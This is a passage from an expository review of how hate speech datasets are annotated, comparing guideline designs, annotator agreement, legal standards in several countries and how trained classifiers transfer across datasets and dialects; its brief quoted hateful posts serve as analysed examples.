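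A single label per post can also hide what annotators agreed on. Bäumler and colleagues point out that one text can attack several groups with varying severity, and they favour allowing several labels per post.

### Prescriptive and descriptive labelling

Whether a minority vote is a mistake depends on the annotators' instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one written rule and set their own opinions aside. In descriptive labelling, they report their own judgement, and the researchers keep any disagreement as information.

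Prescriptive labelling suits a platform that has to enforce a policy consistently. Outsiders can read the rule and object to it, and when annotators disagree, the dataset's builders can infer that someone has misapplied the guideline or that the guideline needs work. However, detailed guidelines take a lot of work to produce, and none covers every post. A leaked copy of Facebook's moderation guidelines ran to 300 pages. Someone also has to decide whose view becomes the rule, and members of targeted groups may have no say in it.

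Descriptive labelling is better for learning how different people react to a post, or for estimating whether users would accept a moderation decision. One commercial dataset that Korotkova and Chung used asked annotators to identify comments "that they personally found toxic". A fan who swore while praising a television episode was not toxic by that standard, although other datasets treat profanity as toxic. To represent a population, however, researchers need dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each post. They also lose much of the information if they reduce the answers to a majority vote. (Perspective's training data, with its shares of votes, keeps some of it.)

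Many datasets mix the two approaches without meaning to. Röttger and colleagues judged that the datasets from Waseem and Hovy and from Davidson and colleagues don't clearly follow either approach, because their guidelines include criteria but also leave room for subjective judgements, such as those about a speaker's intent. They classed the dataset from Founta and colleagues as moderately prescriptive. When two annotators in a mixed dataset vote "hate speech" and one votes "offensive", nobody can tell whether the dissenter misread the definition or has a different view of the tweet. So the label doesn't reliably represent a rule, and three votes are too few for it to represent public opinion.

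A dataset can combine annotators' own judgments with fixed criteria if each has its own questions. Khurana and colleagues describe a study that would let annotators decide which groups can be victims of hate speech, but give them fixed criteria for judging a post's reference to the group and its likely effect. Annotators would answer each question separately, so a researcher could see whether someone decided a post was not hate speech because of the group it targeted or because the attack seemed too mild.

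### Does a definition improve agreement?

A short definition by itself seems to do very little to make annotators agree. Ross and colleagues gave 56 people 20 German tweets about refugees. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct before they began and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (read on the same scale as kappa), ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. The usual minimum is 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Six researchers who knew the common definitions had reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets.

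Showing people the definition made them want Twitter to ban more of the tweets, 32.6% compared with 17.6% in the group that didn't see it. They were slightly less likely to call a tweet hate speech (32.6% against 40.3%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. In all but 18 of 500 cases, they gave the same answer when asked whether a tweet was hate speech and whether it should be banned. They seem to have accepted that tweets that broke the rule should be removed, while still disagreeing about which ones did.

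Röttger and colleagues tested whether longer instructions would help. They divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, one using detailed guidelines and the other using only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

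| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa works like Cohen's but allows more than two annotators. It is low in the first group, despite agreement of almost 74%, because chance alone would have produced about 67%. Annotators in the third group agreed with each other no more than those in the first, and there was no systematic difference between the two groups in which tweets their members disagreed about. People with only a short definition apparently relied on their own opinions.

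The tweets were unusually hard to label because the researchers chose only those on which the original annotators had split two to one. That makes 0.78 more impressive, although it measures only consistency. Sang and Stanton cite an earlier study in which pairs of expert moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46, which suggests that professional experience is no substitute for this kind of guideline.

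### How annotators' attitudes affect their ratings

When annotators rely on their own opinions, their labels depend on who they are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five used African American English and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs. The table gives the correlations between those beliefs and the ratings of the anti-Black posts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

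| Annotator's attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that racist beliefs account statistically for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist these posts were. The annotators' race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants at 3.59, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Recruiting a racially mixed group is therefore not enough to balance the attitudes that most affect ratings. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, annotators with more racist beliefs again tended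 to give anti-Black posts lower ratings.

By contrast, conservative annotators and those with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A dataset labeled by these annotators can therefore miss attacks on Black people and flag their ordinary speech. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

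These differences make labels unstable when panels are small. Suppose 60% of the available annotators would call a post racist. If three of them are chosen at random, a majority will call it racist about 65% of the time. If the researchers recruit elsewhere and only 40% of the annotators there would call it racist, the figure falls to about 35%, even though the post and the instructions are the same.

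Sap and colleagues deliberately asked annotators for their opinions and gave no definition, so their correlations don't show how much attitudes matter under a detailed guideline. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that attitudes would matter less, because annotators with such a guideline rarely disagreed. But the attitudes of whoever writes the guideline can still influence it.

### Borrowed definitions

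Many dataset builders take their definition from somewhere else, even from another country. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from laws, platform policies, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers, covering more than 100 cultures. Of 30 research papers, 17 referred to definitions from other papers, laws or platforms. Three annotators broke each definition in the collection into components, such as the groups it covers, the intention it requires and the acts it prohibits. More than half of the definitions are platform policies translated from the same few texts, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

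One of these papers presents a dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic, spoken in countries including Syria and Jordan. Its definition of hate speech comes from an encyclopedia of the American constitution and covers gender and sexual orientation. In the comparison by Korre and colleagues, the laws of Syria, Jordan and Israel cover neither, and Syria's law covers only race. Labels based on the broader definition would therefore be a poor guide to the law in any of the three countries, though that definition may still be the right choice for a platform or a study of public attitudes.

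Dataset builders can now give the same instructions to a language model, and the wording affects its labels too. Korre and colleagues had three small open models label 500 posts from the social network Gab under different definitions. Llama 3's F1 score was 0.67 with the definition that came with the dataset and 0.78 with a more detailed one from the Macedonian Wikipedia. Mistral's model did worst with that detailed definition and best with a general one from a dictionary. Llama 3 also scored 0.74 with Syria's definition, which covers only race, even though the dataset's labels cover many other kinds of hate. It probably relied more on an existing concept of hate speech than on the definition it was given, much like the people who saw only a short definition.

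### A guideline for Post A

Khurana and colleagues offer five criteria for writing a definition to suit a particular purpose. The criteria are the target groups, whether dominant groups count, who the speaker is, how the text refers to the group, and what effect the words could have. Whoever writes a guideline either makes a choice on each criterion or deliberately leaves it open. Khurana and colleagues demonstrate the method with Dutch law, but it works equally well for a private rule.

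Suppose a local newspaper wants to remove dehumanising comments about refugees, among other groups. Its guideline could read:

1. Does the comment attack people because of their race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, or refugee or immigration status? If not, label it "not hate speech".
2. Treat majority and minority groups alike.
3. Ignore who wrote the comment. If the writer is quoting someone in order to report or condemn the words, label it "not hate speech".
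4. Does the text itself refer to the group, by name or through a slur or stereotype? If not, label it "not hate speech".
5. Does the comment call for violence, hatred or discrimination against the group, or describe its members as animals, dirt or disease? If so, label it "hate speech". If not, label it "not hate speech".

Post A ("Refugees are filth.") is hate speech under this guideline because it attacks people for being refugees, names them and compares them to dirt. "The asylum office is filth" fails the first question because it attacks an institution. Ross and colleagues say existing definitions leave "the refugees will live off our money" unclear. Under this guideline it fails the fifth question, so an editor who wants to remove it has to change the rule, and everyone can see that change.

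Post A would no longer count as hate speech if the newspaper deleted refugee and immigration status from the first question, or if it limited the fifth question to calls for violence, hatred or discrimination. A dataset that stores only the final label would record "not hate speech" in both cases. If annotators record an answer to each question, someone who later disagrees about refugees can find the affected posts and relabel them without starting again.

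## Labelling posts by criminal law

The newspaper's guideline for Post A split a private rule into questions that annotators could answer one at a time. To find out what share of hateful posts is illegal, researchers have split a criminal offence into questions in the same way, or have asked people with legal training to apply statutes directly. Their estimates range from under 1% to more than half, depending on which posts they collected, which law they applied and how many annotators had to agree.

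### The EU offence as a decision tree

*A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, by Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, starts from the EU Framework Decision because every member state has to punish at least the conduct it describes. The team dropped the requirement that the speech be public, since a public social media post always meets it. They also dropped the optional conditions that only a few states add, such as a disturbance of public order. Annotators then have three questions to answer:

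1. Does the post refer to a group of people, or to an individual as a member of a group? If not, it is not punishable.
2. Do race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin define the group? If not, the post is not punishable.
3. Does the post incite hatred or violence against the group? If it does either, it is punishable.

For the third question, Zufall and colleagues used German case law, under which inciting requires more than expressing rejection or contempt, and violence includes pogroms and forcible expulsion as well as assault. When irony or sarcasm leaves a post's meaning in doubt, they suggest deciding in the poster's favour, as a criminal court would.

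Post A ("Refugees are filth.") fails the second question because the team considers "refugees" and "foreigners" too general to identify a race or an origin, although German law protects refugees as a section of the population. Post B, the insult to one person, fails the first question. Post C, the calm proposal to bar members of a religion from public office, passes the first two questions but fails the third.

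The tree can also be stricter on speakers than a German court would be. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) discusses a post from the team's dataset that calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and says they deserve to be wiped out. The post names a national group and calls for violence, so it passes all three questions. Von Cossel argues that it is still not an offence under § 130(1), which also requires that speech be suited to disturbing the public peace. On this reading, that condition requires a realistic threat of exclusion, which Germans do not face because they are the majority in Germany.

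Zufall and colleagues first tested a version of their scheme on 156 invented posts. They could not use real ones because German prosecutors must open an investigation into every punishable post they are shown. Prosecutors from a cybercrime centre judged the posts under § 130, relying on their own training, and agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of § 130 agreed very little, but those who answered the team's questions agreed more, both with one another and with the prosecutors.

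Two paid laypeople then labelled the full dataset of 1,000 German posts, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators.

| Question | The two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target group | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Any targeting conduct | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Inciting violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
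| Inciting hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Agreement is between 0.52 and 0.70 on the two main parts, group and conduct, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on punishability. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation. The figures for inciting hatred support this, since the annotators recognised calls for violence much more reliably than attempts to stir up hatred. Another, simpler reason for the drop is that the punishable label follows automatically from the other answers, so a disagreement about either the group or the conduct is enough to change it.

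Von Cossel reports that the two laypeople disagreed on whether 132 of the 1,000 posts were punishable. A legal expert settled the disagreements before the team trained a classifier. The final labels mark about 40 posts as punishable, about a third as many as the laypeople had disagreed on.

### Why so few of the abusive tweets were punishable

The 1,000 posts came from five sources:

| Source | Posts | Punishable |
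|---|---|---|
| Invented by volunteers | 157 | 13.5% |
| Web search for posts that appeared in court decisions | 80 | 6.2% |
| Collected by an initiative against hate speech | 88 | 10.2% |
| Tweets labelled as abuse or insult in GermEval 2019 | 425 | 0.9% |
| Inoffensive tweets on similar topics | 250 | 0.0% |

GermEval is a series of competitions in which research teams test their software on the same German texts. Its annotators had labelled 425 of these tweets as abuse or insult, but only four (0.9%) met the conditions of the EU offence.

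Posts often failed to meet the legal definition because of whom they targeted. The annotators recorded 155 attacks on or mentions of foreigners and migrants and 93 of left-wing or Green politicians and supporters, compared with 81 of Muslims and 46 of Jews. They found incitement to violence about 120 times. Since only about 40 posts were punishable, at least two thirds of those calls for violence must have concerned people outside the Framework Decision's list, including one for somebody to shoot "left-wing sons of bitches".

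A German prosecutor could still charge the person who wrote that post with another offence, such as publicly inciting a crime. Many of the 425 tweets were insults, which Germany punishes separately. The 0.9% covers only one offence, in the minimum form that EU law requires, so the share of abusive tweets that are illegal in Germany is probably higher.

The posts from court decisions show the same limit, since only about five of the 80 were punishable under the tree. The courts may have acquitted some defendants, convicted others of insult, or applied Germany's longer list of protected groups.

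The invented posts have a different weakness. Nine volunteers had instructions to write incitement to hatred and saw real examples first, yet only about 21 of their 157 posts qualified. Some of the targets they were given, such as women and refugees, are not on the EU list. Those 21 posts make up about half of all the punishable posts in the dataset, so a model trained on it learns partly from what nine people thought illegal speech looks like. (The team found the invented posts nearly indistinguishable in form from real ones, but could not rule out differences in topic.)

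### Eleven definitions from Canada and the platforms

In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) checked how well the labels on posts from five existing English datasets matched enforceable rules. They assembled eleven definitions: two from Canada's Criminal Code, four from the human rights codes of Canadian provinces and territories, and five from the December 2022 policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok.

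Ten law students labelled the posts under a law professor's supervision. At least three of them read each post and chose "violates", "does not violate" or "unclear", and the majority choice became the label. A post counted as a violation if it met any of the eleven definitions.

| Dataset | Posts | Hate speech under the old labels | Violates at least one definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 418 | Not comparable | 10 |
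| SBIC (stereotypes and implied hostility) | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| HateXplain (mostly explicit posts) | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Implicit Hate Speech | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| CounterContext (Reddit comments with context) | 10 | 7 | 0 |

In the four small samples, the old labels marked 33 of 70 posts as hate speech, and the students found 12 violations. (The paper gives a total of 39 for the old labels, but its rows add up to 33.) The 418 news comments are a more direct test of toxicity, because Luo and colleagues drew them at random from comments with a toxicity value above 0.5. Of these, 10 (2.4%) violated any of the definitions.

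The number of posts labelled as hate changed most in the Implicit Hate Speech dataset, falling from 9 of 20 to none. The dataset collects hints and insinuations, such as the question of why anyone would lend money to a person who could be deported at any time. The original label for that post was hate, but Luo and colleagues class it as discrimination against immigrants because it does not directly insult, dehumanise or humiliate them. They debated including rules against discrimination in their definitions but left them out, which partly explains why they labelled none of the posts as hate.

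HateXplain showed the opposite pattern. At least two posts that its original annotators had not called hate speech fell under one of the definitions. A difference of two posts in a sample of 20 is weak evidence, but it illustrates that a legal or platform rule can cover posts that a dataset's annotators put in another category, so the rule is not necessarily a narrower version of the dataset's label.

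In these counts, a post is a violation even if it broke only TikTok's rules or only Alberta's human rights code, which normally leads to compensation rather than prison. Across all five datasets, 22 of 488 posts (4.5%) were violations. That share is the most that could have broken Canadian criminal law, and the actual share may be much lower.

The students' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.623) was just below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. They also marked more posts as "unclear" (28) than as violations. Some of the unclear posts contained hateful language whose meaning depended on missing context.

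Because violations were rare, the team asked the students to rewrite harmless posts until they violated a definition. The students found this difficult but produced 179 edited posts, and the team added more examples from HateXplain. The enlarged set contains 165 violations among 704 posts, or 23%. Since the team built the set this way, that percentage doesn't measure how common illegal speech is.

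### A hundred hateful tweets under three national laws

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used 100 English tweets that crowdworkers had already labelled hateful. The tweets came from HatEval, a dataset of hate speech against women and immigrants. Three annotators decided whether each tweet could be prosecuted in Greece, in Italy and in the UK. One was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, one was studying for a master's degree in criminology, and one had a master's degree in European law.

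The annotators spent about ten hours on the work, three reading the laws and seven judging the tweets. Along the way, they had to look up further legislation, slang, abbreviations and hashtags. At that rate, one person would take about 700 hours to label 10,000 tweets, not counting the time spent reading the laws.

| Law | All three said prosecutable | Two of three | One of three | None | Average kappa |
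|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.42 |
| UK | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.43 |

If a tweet counts as illegal only when all three annotators agree, the totals are 4, 9 and 8. A majority vote raises them to 20, 25 and 19. If one annotator's opinion is enough, the totals are 52, 42 and 41. The results therefore depend far more on the rule for combining votes than on the choice of country. Under Greek law, the share ranges from 4% to 52%.

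One of the disputed tweets read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two annotators did not think that a call for deportation necessarily had a racial motive. The third judged the tweet prosecutable after considering when it appeared, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and was the only one to rely on the kind of evidence a court would hear. Korre and colleagues do not treat either reading as a mistake, and they point out that they had not told annotators whether to use such background knowledge.

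The Greek law may have caused more disagreement because it requires more guesswork. It covers incitement to acts of violence or hatred only if the speech endangers both public order and people's life, physical integrity or freedom, and nobody can tell from a single tweet whether it does. Italian law also covers propaganda based on ideas of superiority or on racial or ethnic hatred, which is easier to recognise in a text.

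Korre and colleagues found that Italy's hate speech law leaves out gender. It covers racial, ethnic, national and religious grounds, so even a violently worded attack on women for being women falls outside it. They suggest that such tweets might be punishable in Greece and the UK, but the statutes they gave the annotators offer little support for this. The UK extracts deal with race and religion, and the Greek law lists gender identity and sexual orientation but not sex. HatEval's crowdworkers counted hatred of women as hate speech, but all three countries' hate speech laws, as printed in the paper, seem to leave most of it out.

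The counts for the UK and Italy may also be too low. According to Korre and colleagues, the main criterion was whether a tweet could incite violence, which the annotators found hard to judge without context. But the UK offences concern stirring up hatred, and the Italian ones include propaganda. An annotator who looked for incitement to violence under all three laws would have missed some tweets that those two countries' laws cover. The annotators also noticed tweets that could lead to an insult or defamation case, but they did not count these as hate speech.

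### German offences beyond incitement

Insult has a much larger place in *DeTox* (Demus, Pitz and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 10,278 German tweets from the first half of 2021. The team designed it to support the state of Hesse's reporting centre for hate comments. Six students labelled the tweets, with three assigned to each one. They judged toxicity, hate speech and criminal relevance separately, and for criminal relevance they could choose from 14 sections of the German Criminal Code.

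About half of the tweets came from keyword searches and the rest from conversations.

| Label | Keyword tweets | Conversation tweets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 880 (17.8%) | 235 (4.4%) | 1,115 (10.9%) |
| Criminally relevant | 99 (2.0%) | 32 (0.6%) | 131 (1.3%) |
| Hate speech labels per criminal label | 8.9 | 7.3 | 8.5 |

Toxic tweets, many of them the same ones, made up 9.6% of the total. A tweet counted as toxic if it averaged more than 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Von Cossel puts the ratio of toxicity labels to illegality labels at roughly nine to one, but the published percentages give 7.6 to one for toxicity and 8.5 to one for hate speech. The ratio is fairly stable across the two halves of the dataset, although hate speech was four times as common in the keyword half.

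The criminal tweets are not a subset of the toxic or hateful ones, so it doesn't follow that one in nine toxic tweets is illegal. Insult was by far the most common offence, followed by malicious gossip, so a student could mark a tweet like Post B as criminal without calling it hate speech. Tweets were also often marked as hate speech but not as criminal. The students' definition of hate speech included attacks on people for their political attitudes, which was the most frequent type in the dataset, and most political abuse breaks no law.

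Demus and colleagues warn readers to treat the legal labels carefully, because neither they nor the students had any legal background. The students' agreement on criminal relevance was about 0.94 on a coefficient called AC1, but with a label this rare, annotators can reach a high AC1 mostly by agreeing on the many tweets that are obviously lawful. Twitter may also have deleted some of the worst tweets before the team collected them.

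For *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), six public prosecutors who handle reported hate comments every day labelled 351 comments. The full collection drew heavily on comments that non-lawyers had marked as potentially illegal, including some from DeTox. The prosecutors judged that 158 of the 351 (45%) did not constitute any of the offences in the study. Kums and colleagues report that their final labels differ significantly from the earlier ones. The 45% is not an error rate for the earlier annotators, because the collection also included hateful comments that they had considered lawful.

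Some of the prosecutors' distinctions would surprise a person who labels by tone:

- "Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!" is lawful on its own, while a comment saying that all Muslims should be shot is incitement.
- "Heil Hitler" is always an offence, while a Nazi-era slogan against communists is not necessarily one without further evidence of an extremist context.
- Calling a user a disgusting fat pig is a criminal insult, while calling someone a coward and a "limp fry" for spreading racism is lawful criticism of behaviour.

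The six prosecutors were unanimous. Two groups of students and academic staff labelled another 839 comments after a workshop with prosecutors produced a detailed guideline. Before discussing their differences, the groups reached Fleiss' kappas of 0.61 and 0.81, which are good results for non-lawyers. However, Kums and colleagues left out comments on which a group still disagreed after discussion. One praised the killing of police officers, and the annotators could not tell whether it referred to a recent crime. A reporting centre has to decide such cases too, so the published dataset is somewhat easier to label than the comments a centre receives.

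*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on posts that may break §§ 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code, which cover insult, malicious gossip and defamation.

### How many of 1,000 abusive posts are illegal?

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 posts, all of them abusive. If 0.9% are punishable under the Framework Decision, as among the GermEval tweets, about nine are illegal. The detector then has a precision of 1.00 for abuse and 0.009 for this offence. Detecting abuse better would not raise its precision for the offence, because its precision for abuse is already perfect.

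The estimate of nine rests on four tweets. With a sample of 425, the statistical uncertainty alone runs from about three to 24 illegal posts per 1,000. Changing the law or the source of the posts makes a bigger difference:

| Posts | Standard | Posts per 1,000 that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| German tweets labelled abuse or insult | EU Framework Decision | 9 |
| News comments with toxicity above 0.5 | Any of eleven Canadian or platform definitions | 24 |
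| Hateful tweets about women and immigrants | Greek, Italian or UK law, all three annotators agreeing | 40 to 90 |
| The same tweets | The same laws, two of three annotators agreeing | 190 to 250 |
| Comments that prosecutors labelled, from a collection chosen partly for likely illegality | Several German offences | 550 |

The last row is closest to the work of a reporting centre, where users have already picked out comments they consider criminal. The first two rows are closer to what a general toxicity detector would flag. A platform that wanted its own figure would need lawyers to label a random sample of its flagged posts for each country. If 0.9% of those posts were illegal, the lawyers would have to read more than 5,500 to find 50 illegal ones.

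The number of illegal posts an abuse detector would miss is harder to estimate. None of the 250 inoffensive tweets was punishable, but a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of one in a thousand. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts were abusive and 0.9% of those were illegal, the abusive posts would include nine illegal ones. If 0.1% of the other 99,000 were illegal, that would add 99 illegal posts, and the detector would miss all of those.

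Almost all of these labels are predictions about what a court would decide. Researchers cannot easily replace them with verdicts because, as von Cossel notes, German courts publish only about 1% of their decisions. With fuller evidence, a judge might acquit some of the people who wrote the nine posts, and a few of the other 991 posts might lead to a conviction for an offence that the annotators were not asked about.

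## What a trained classifier carries to other data and other countries

Most classifiers are trained on labelled posts and not on the definition, so they will use any pattern of wording that separates hateful posts from harmless ones, including patterns unrelated to the definition.

### How labels become weights

The simplest classifiers show how this works. For their 2019 study of racial bias, Davidson and colleagues trained models that break each tweet into single words and phrases of two or three words. Training gives each word or phrase a weight. The classifier adds up the weights it finds in a tweet and turns the sum s into a score between 0 and 1:

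score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a newspaper's guideline bans dehumanising comments about refugees, and its classifier starts every comment at −3, adds 1 for "refugees" and adds 3.5 for "filth" (all invented numbers). Post A ("Refugees are filth.") has a sum of 1.5 and scores 0.82. If the guideline had not covered refugees, annotators would have labelled such comments "not hate speech", and "refugees" might have ended up with a weight of −1. Post A would then score 0.38. The first classifier also gives "The asylum office is filth" a score of 0.62, although the guideline doesn't protect institutions. It has learned that "filth" often appears in hateful comments, but not that the target must be people.

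Larger neural networks use word order and context, but they also learn the definition only through the labels. The guideline, the choice of posts and the annotators' habits all affect the same weights, so nobody can change the influence of one in the finished model without changing the influence of the others.

A site that changes its definition therefore has to relabel its examples and retrain the model. Relabelling takes far longer than retraining. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained models on 39,568 posts with a single graphics processor, which took 50 minutes for the smallest language model and about 35 hours for the largest. At the pace of the annotators who judged tweets under Greek, Italian and UK law, one person would need about 2,800 hours to label the same posts.

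### The same label in different datasets

Combining existing datasets would save some of that work if their labels meant the same thing. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English datasets and found that the labels often differ in meaning. "Aggression" covers hostility of any kind in TRAC, a set of Facebook comments, but only a type of hate speech in HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants. In the 2017 dataset from Davidson and colleagues, a tweet can't be labeled both hate speech and offensive. Jigsaw's labels for Wikipedia comments treat identity hate as a type of toxicity, yet 54 comments are labeled as identity hate but not as toxic.

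Fortuna and colleagues also compared the posts themselves. They represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers, and averaged these lists over all the posts in a category. The posts that Waseem and Hovy labelled sexist were closer to Jigsaw's "toxic" comments than to the tweets that another dataset labels misogynous. TRAC's aggression and Jigsaw's toxicity, both meant as general terms for abuse, were not close to each other.

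These distances depend on both what people wrote about and how annotators applied a label. Waseem and Hovy's racism category was the most uniform, and Fortuna and colleagues took this as a sign of a clear definition. But the same nine users wrote all of those tweets, which could explain the uniformity just as well.

Bäumler and colleagues, who reviewed 28 datasets in 2025, warn that the same label can still mean different things, which makes classifiers harder to compare and to reuse on other data.

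### Performance on unfamiliar data

Classifiers that did well on the dataset they were trained on usually did badly on other datasets. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt several published models and tested each on four datasets. The models' F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, were 0.70 to 0.86 on held-out posts from the dataset they were trained on and 0.11 to 0.51 on the other three. The lowest score, from a model tested on Wikipedia comments, is about what a model would get by flagging every comment.

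When the team retrained the models on each dataset in turn, the scores recovered, and the different designs performed about equally well. The training data therefore mattered much more than the model design.

Larger models lose less performance when tested on other datasets, but their results still depend on the dataset. Girón and colleagues trained 12 models on one dataset at a time and tested them on four others. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance level) for three of them. BERT is a small language model from 2018, while Gemma 3 and Mistral are much larger and more recent.

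| Training data | Model | AUC on the same dataset | Average AUC on four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech (broad range of targets) | BERT | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| | Mistral 24B | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| HateXplain (mostly explicit posts) | BERT | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| | Mistral 24B | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | BERT | 0.85 | 0.67 |
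| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| | Mistral 24B | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Mistral's model lost no performance on average after training on the broad dataset. After training on HateXplain, it did little better than chance on HateCheck, a set of test sentences written to expose common mistakes. Its score on HateXplain did not reveal this weakness, so a buyer who sees only a vendor's results on the vendor's own data cannot tell these two cases apart.

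The AUC also makes transfer look easier than it is, because a model can rank unfamiliar posts well and still flag far too many or too few of them at its old threshold.

### Definitions, topics and style

A classifier can fail on new data because the new annotators followed a different definition, or because the posts concern other groups and use other words. More training posts can fix the second problem but not the first. If annotators label a quoted rap lyric sexist in one dataset and merely offensive in another, no classifier can match both labels.

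Gröndahl and colleagues gave five classifiers tweets that Davidson and colleagues' annotators had called offensive but not hateful. Four of the classifiers each labelled 60% to 77% of the tweets as hate. Their training data had no separate category for offensive language, so much of this error probably comes from the definition of hate. The fifth classifier correctly labelled 89% of the tweets as not hateful, but it did so because it treated unfamiliar words as a sign of harmless speech. It was trained on a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims, and more than 40% of the words in the average test sentence were not in its training data.

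Cross-dataset scores alone can't show how much of a drop comes from the posts and how much from the labeling, because two datasets usually differ in both. Researchers have since run cleaner tests across countries, some with different people labeling the same posts and others with the same guideline applied to different posts.

### African American English

Unfamiliar style can also lead a classifier to flag harmless posts within a single country. Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and ran each one on tweets by two groups of American users. A statistical model had linked the wording of the first group (1.1 million tweets) to Black neighbourhoods and that of the second (14.5 million tweets) to white ones. The table gives the share of each group's tweets that received a negative label. Besides the three datasets described earlier, it includes one that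 Golbeck and colleagues labelled for harassment.

| Training data | Label | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
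| | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Nobody had labelled the tweets in the two groups, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people swore. To check this, the researchers compared only tweets containing the same word, either a common sexist insult or a variant of a racial slur that many Black Americans use among themselves. In most cases the gap narrowed but did not disappear.

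Also in 2019, Sap, Card and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They traced the problem to the annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the instructions pointed out its dialect.

It is unclear how far this gap persists in recent models. Girón and colleagues did not compare dialects in their 2026 tests. Davidson and colleagues expected the bias to come from the training data rather than the type of classifier, so a newer model trained on the same labels could well repeat it. According to *The Escalating Challenge of Online Hate Speech*, Arkaitz Zubiaga, who co-leads a social data science lab at Queen Mary University of London, told Al Jazeera in June 2026 that AI models also tend to misclassify reclaimed language as hate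 speech.

### The same posts in five English-speaking countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares how annotators in different countries label the same posts. Its dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 posts: 980 from SBIC, the mostly North American dataset on stereotypes, and 600 comments from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa. The team recruited 1,061 annotators in those four countries and the United States and showed them all the United Nations' definition of hate speech. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

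The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. The labels from a pair of countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. Annotators in four countries labelled a British comment containing a slur for Travellers as hate speech, while those in Australia did not.

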